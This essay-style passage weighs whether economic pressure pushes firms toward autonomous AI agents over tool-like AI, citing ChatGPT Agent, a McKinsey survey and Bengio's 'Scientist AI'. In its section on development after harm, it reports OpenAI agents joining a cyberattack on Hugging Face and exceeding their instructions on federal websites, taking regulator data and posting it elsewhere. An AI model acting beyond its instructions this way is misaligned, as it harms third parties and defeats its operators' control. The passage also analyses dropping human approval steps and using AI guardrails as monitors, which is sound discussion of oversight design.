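OpenAI was still working on agents that use the web eight years after *World of Bits*. Casey Chu, who worked on ChatGPT Agent, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that its computer-use part was code-named "World of Bits 2". He guessed that training now used something like 100,000 times as much computation. His team had spent two or three years just getting the model to complete basic tasks, so that reinforcement learning had some successes to build on.

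By then, researchers already knew that a language model could click on a button, but work on these agents had still grown, as the economic pressure explanation predicts. The reasons for the work had also changed. Chu's colleague Isa Fulford said that the team starts from what it wants people to be able to do with the product and works backwards to the training. OpenAI had merged two earlier agents, one for research and one for tasks such as shopping, partly because users kept asking for both at once, for example to research a trip and then book it.

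This is good evidence for the economic claim as it applies to OpenAI in 2025. It is not conclusive, because a researcher with a long-standing ambition would also persist, and the goal of 2017 was still some way off, with picking a date from a calendar still hard. The teams were also small, with three or four people on one of the earlier agents and about six to eight on the other.

The best recent figures on customers come from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). McKinsey asked about agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a job by themselves. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents, meaning they had gone beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed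 at about 22%.

A growing number of large companies are therefore paying for systems that act, which supports the economic claim. The financial benefit is less clear, since the share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their company's operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that agents in particular are unprofitable, and the companies already in the 37% may have gained more than before. But most of the companies that adopted agents over the year presumably did so because they expected them to save money, as Adept's investors had, though some may have been following fashion.

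The survey gives less support to the claim that agents will displace tools. Chatbots remained the most widely used kind of AI, and 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling them across the whole business, against about 20% for agents. Use of both can grow at the same time, because a company may use an agent to process invoices and a chatbot to help draft letters.

About a third of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. In these cases, agents took business from ordinary software firms, but not necessarily from AI that only gives advice.

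### Approval steps and firms that hold back

ChatGPT Agent asks the user before it takes a destructive action or when it needs a login. Otherwise it works alone, and Chu described a new way of using it, in which "you ask the agent for a task and then you step away". It took 28 minutes to produce a financial model of OpenAI.

Working like this makes approvals slower than they were in 2022. Someone who is watching can approve a request in a second or two, but if they have gone to a meeting, the agent has to wait until they come back. Suppose an agent has 30 minutes of work to do, asks for permission six times, and waits five minutes on average for each answer. The job then takes an hour, and removing the requests would double the speed. The longer agents can work without going wrong, the more a company gains by leaving them alone, much as Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law implies.

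OpenAI seems to be moving in that direction. Fulford said that users had to start every task at the time, but that in future the agent should do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". This is an intention, however, and the agent still needed approval for destructive actions. In the McKinsey survey, the companies getting most from AI were also more likely than others to have decided how and when a person must check its output. Such a rule can remove checks as well as add them, since it also identifies work that nobody needs to check. A record of firms dropping particular approvals, with the time saved and the cost of the extra mistakes, would settle the matter.

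These same companies, which Tinkoff and colleagues call "high performers", are the nearest thing to evidence that firms without agents lose ground. They were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents other than coding agents. But the sample included only 92 of them, about 6% of the total, and they qualified by attributing at least 5% of their operating profit to AI, which a company that uses little AI could hardly have done. They also spent more on AI, and nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their work around it, compared with a quarter of the others.

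Tinkoff and colleagues also did not report whether companies without agents had lost customers. If going without agents were already ruinous, smaller firms would probably be rushing to adopt them, but their use of agents has not grown. They may be right to wait, or they may lack the money and staff.

This measurement has long been missing. The research group AI Impacts created a page called *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?*, which was still a stub in July 2024. The group judged that systems with preferences of their own would often be commercially desirable, but gave no figure for the incentive.

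### Development after known harm

A company that keeps building a product after the product has done harm must have a strong reason to continue. OpenAI has faced this choice twice. It halted development in July 2026, after its agents took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and again in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company had just disclosed that agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, they took public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

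OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had further safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it was restarting both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the new arrangements block internet access. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

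The pauses are weak evidence against the idea that economic pressure is irresistible. They were voluntary, and OpenAI had already said in August that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But 11 days is a short pause, and a laboratory driven only by curiosity would probably also have resumed once it thought it had fixed the problem.

Two details are better evidence for separating economic pressure from curiosity. OpenAI restricted what its agents could reach and went on training them, when it could have kept its most capable models as advisers. The heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had also both called for the whole industry to slow down. A curious researcher who thinks the work is moving too fast can stop, so a company that wants everyone to slow down but carries on in the meantime behaves as though stopping alone would do it serious harm.

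A company that retreated to tools might lose something other than sales. President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because he wanted America to keep its lead over China, and a laboratory might also fear losing its influence over how others build AI. So OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is fairly strong evidence of competitive pressure, but weaker evidence for Gwern's economic argument, which relies on customers and savings. It also supports the claim that agents displace tools to the extent that one leading company would accept serious trouble rather than retreat to tools, though other companies may decide differently.

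### Scientist AI, a system meant to stay a tool

Some researchers want to resist the pressure by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to cause a certain side effect, and then decide what to do.

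Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. It would then have no incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim that this would stop people from turning the system into an agent. Someone could recreate the action loop by asking the system how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. They also agree with much of Gwern's economic argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI that is "more agentic and autonomous", and they point to the profit motive. But they have no new measurements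 of this, and they were arguing for a change of course, so their view carries less weight than the behaviour of buyers.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI might reduce the pressure to remove oversight. It could act as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the chance that each proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. Suppose an agent takes 4 seconds to prepare an action, a person takes 60 seconds to check it, and a guardrail takes 1. Each action then takes 64 seconds with the person and 5 with the guardrail. A firm that replaced the person with the guardrail would get most of the speed of an unsupervised agent and still have a check on it. Agents would not displace tools in this case, because every agent would need a tool to check its actions.

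A working Scientist AI would also provide a test that past systems have not. If it were about as capable as the best agents, and most customers were content to read its answers and act on them themselves, both the economic claim and the claim about displacement would be in serious doubt. If customers soon began feeding it the results of their actions because that saved them money, this would be the clearest confirmation of Gwern's argument. Bengio and colleagues evidently take this second outcome seriously, since they call for security measures and laws, as well as technical safeguards, to prevent it.
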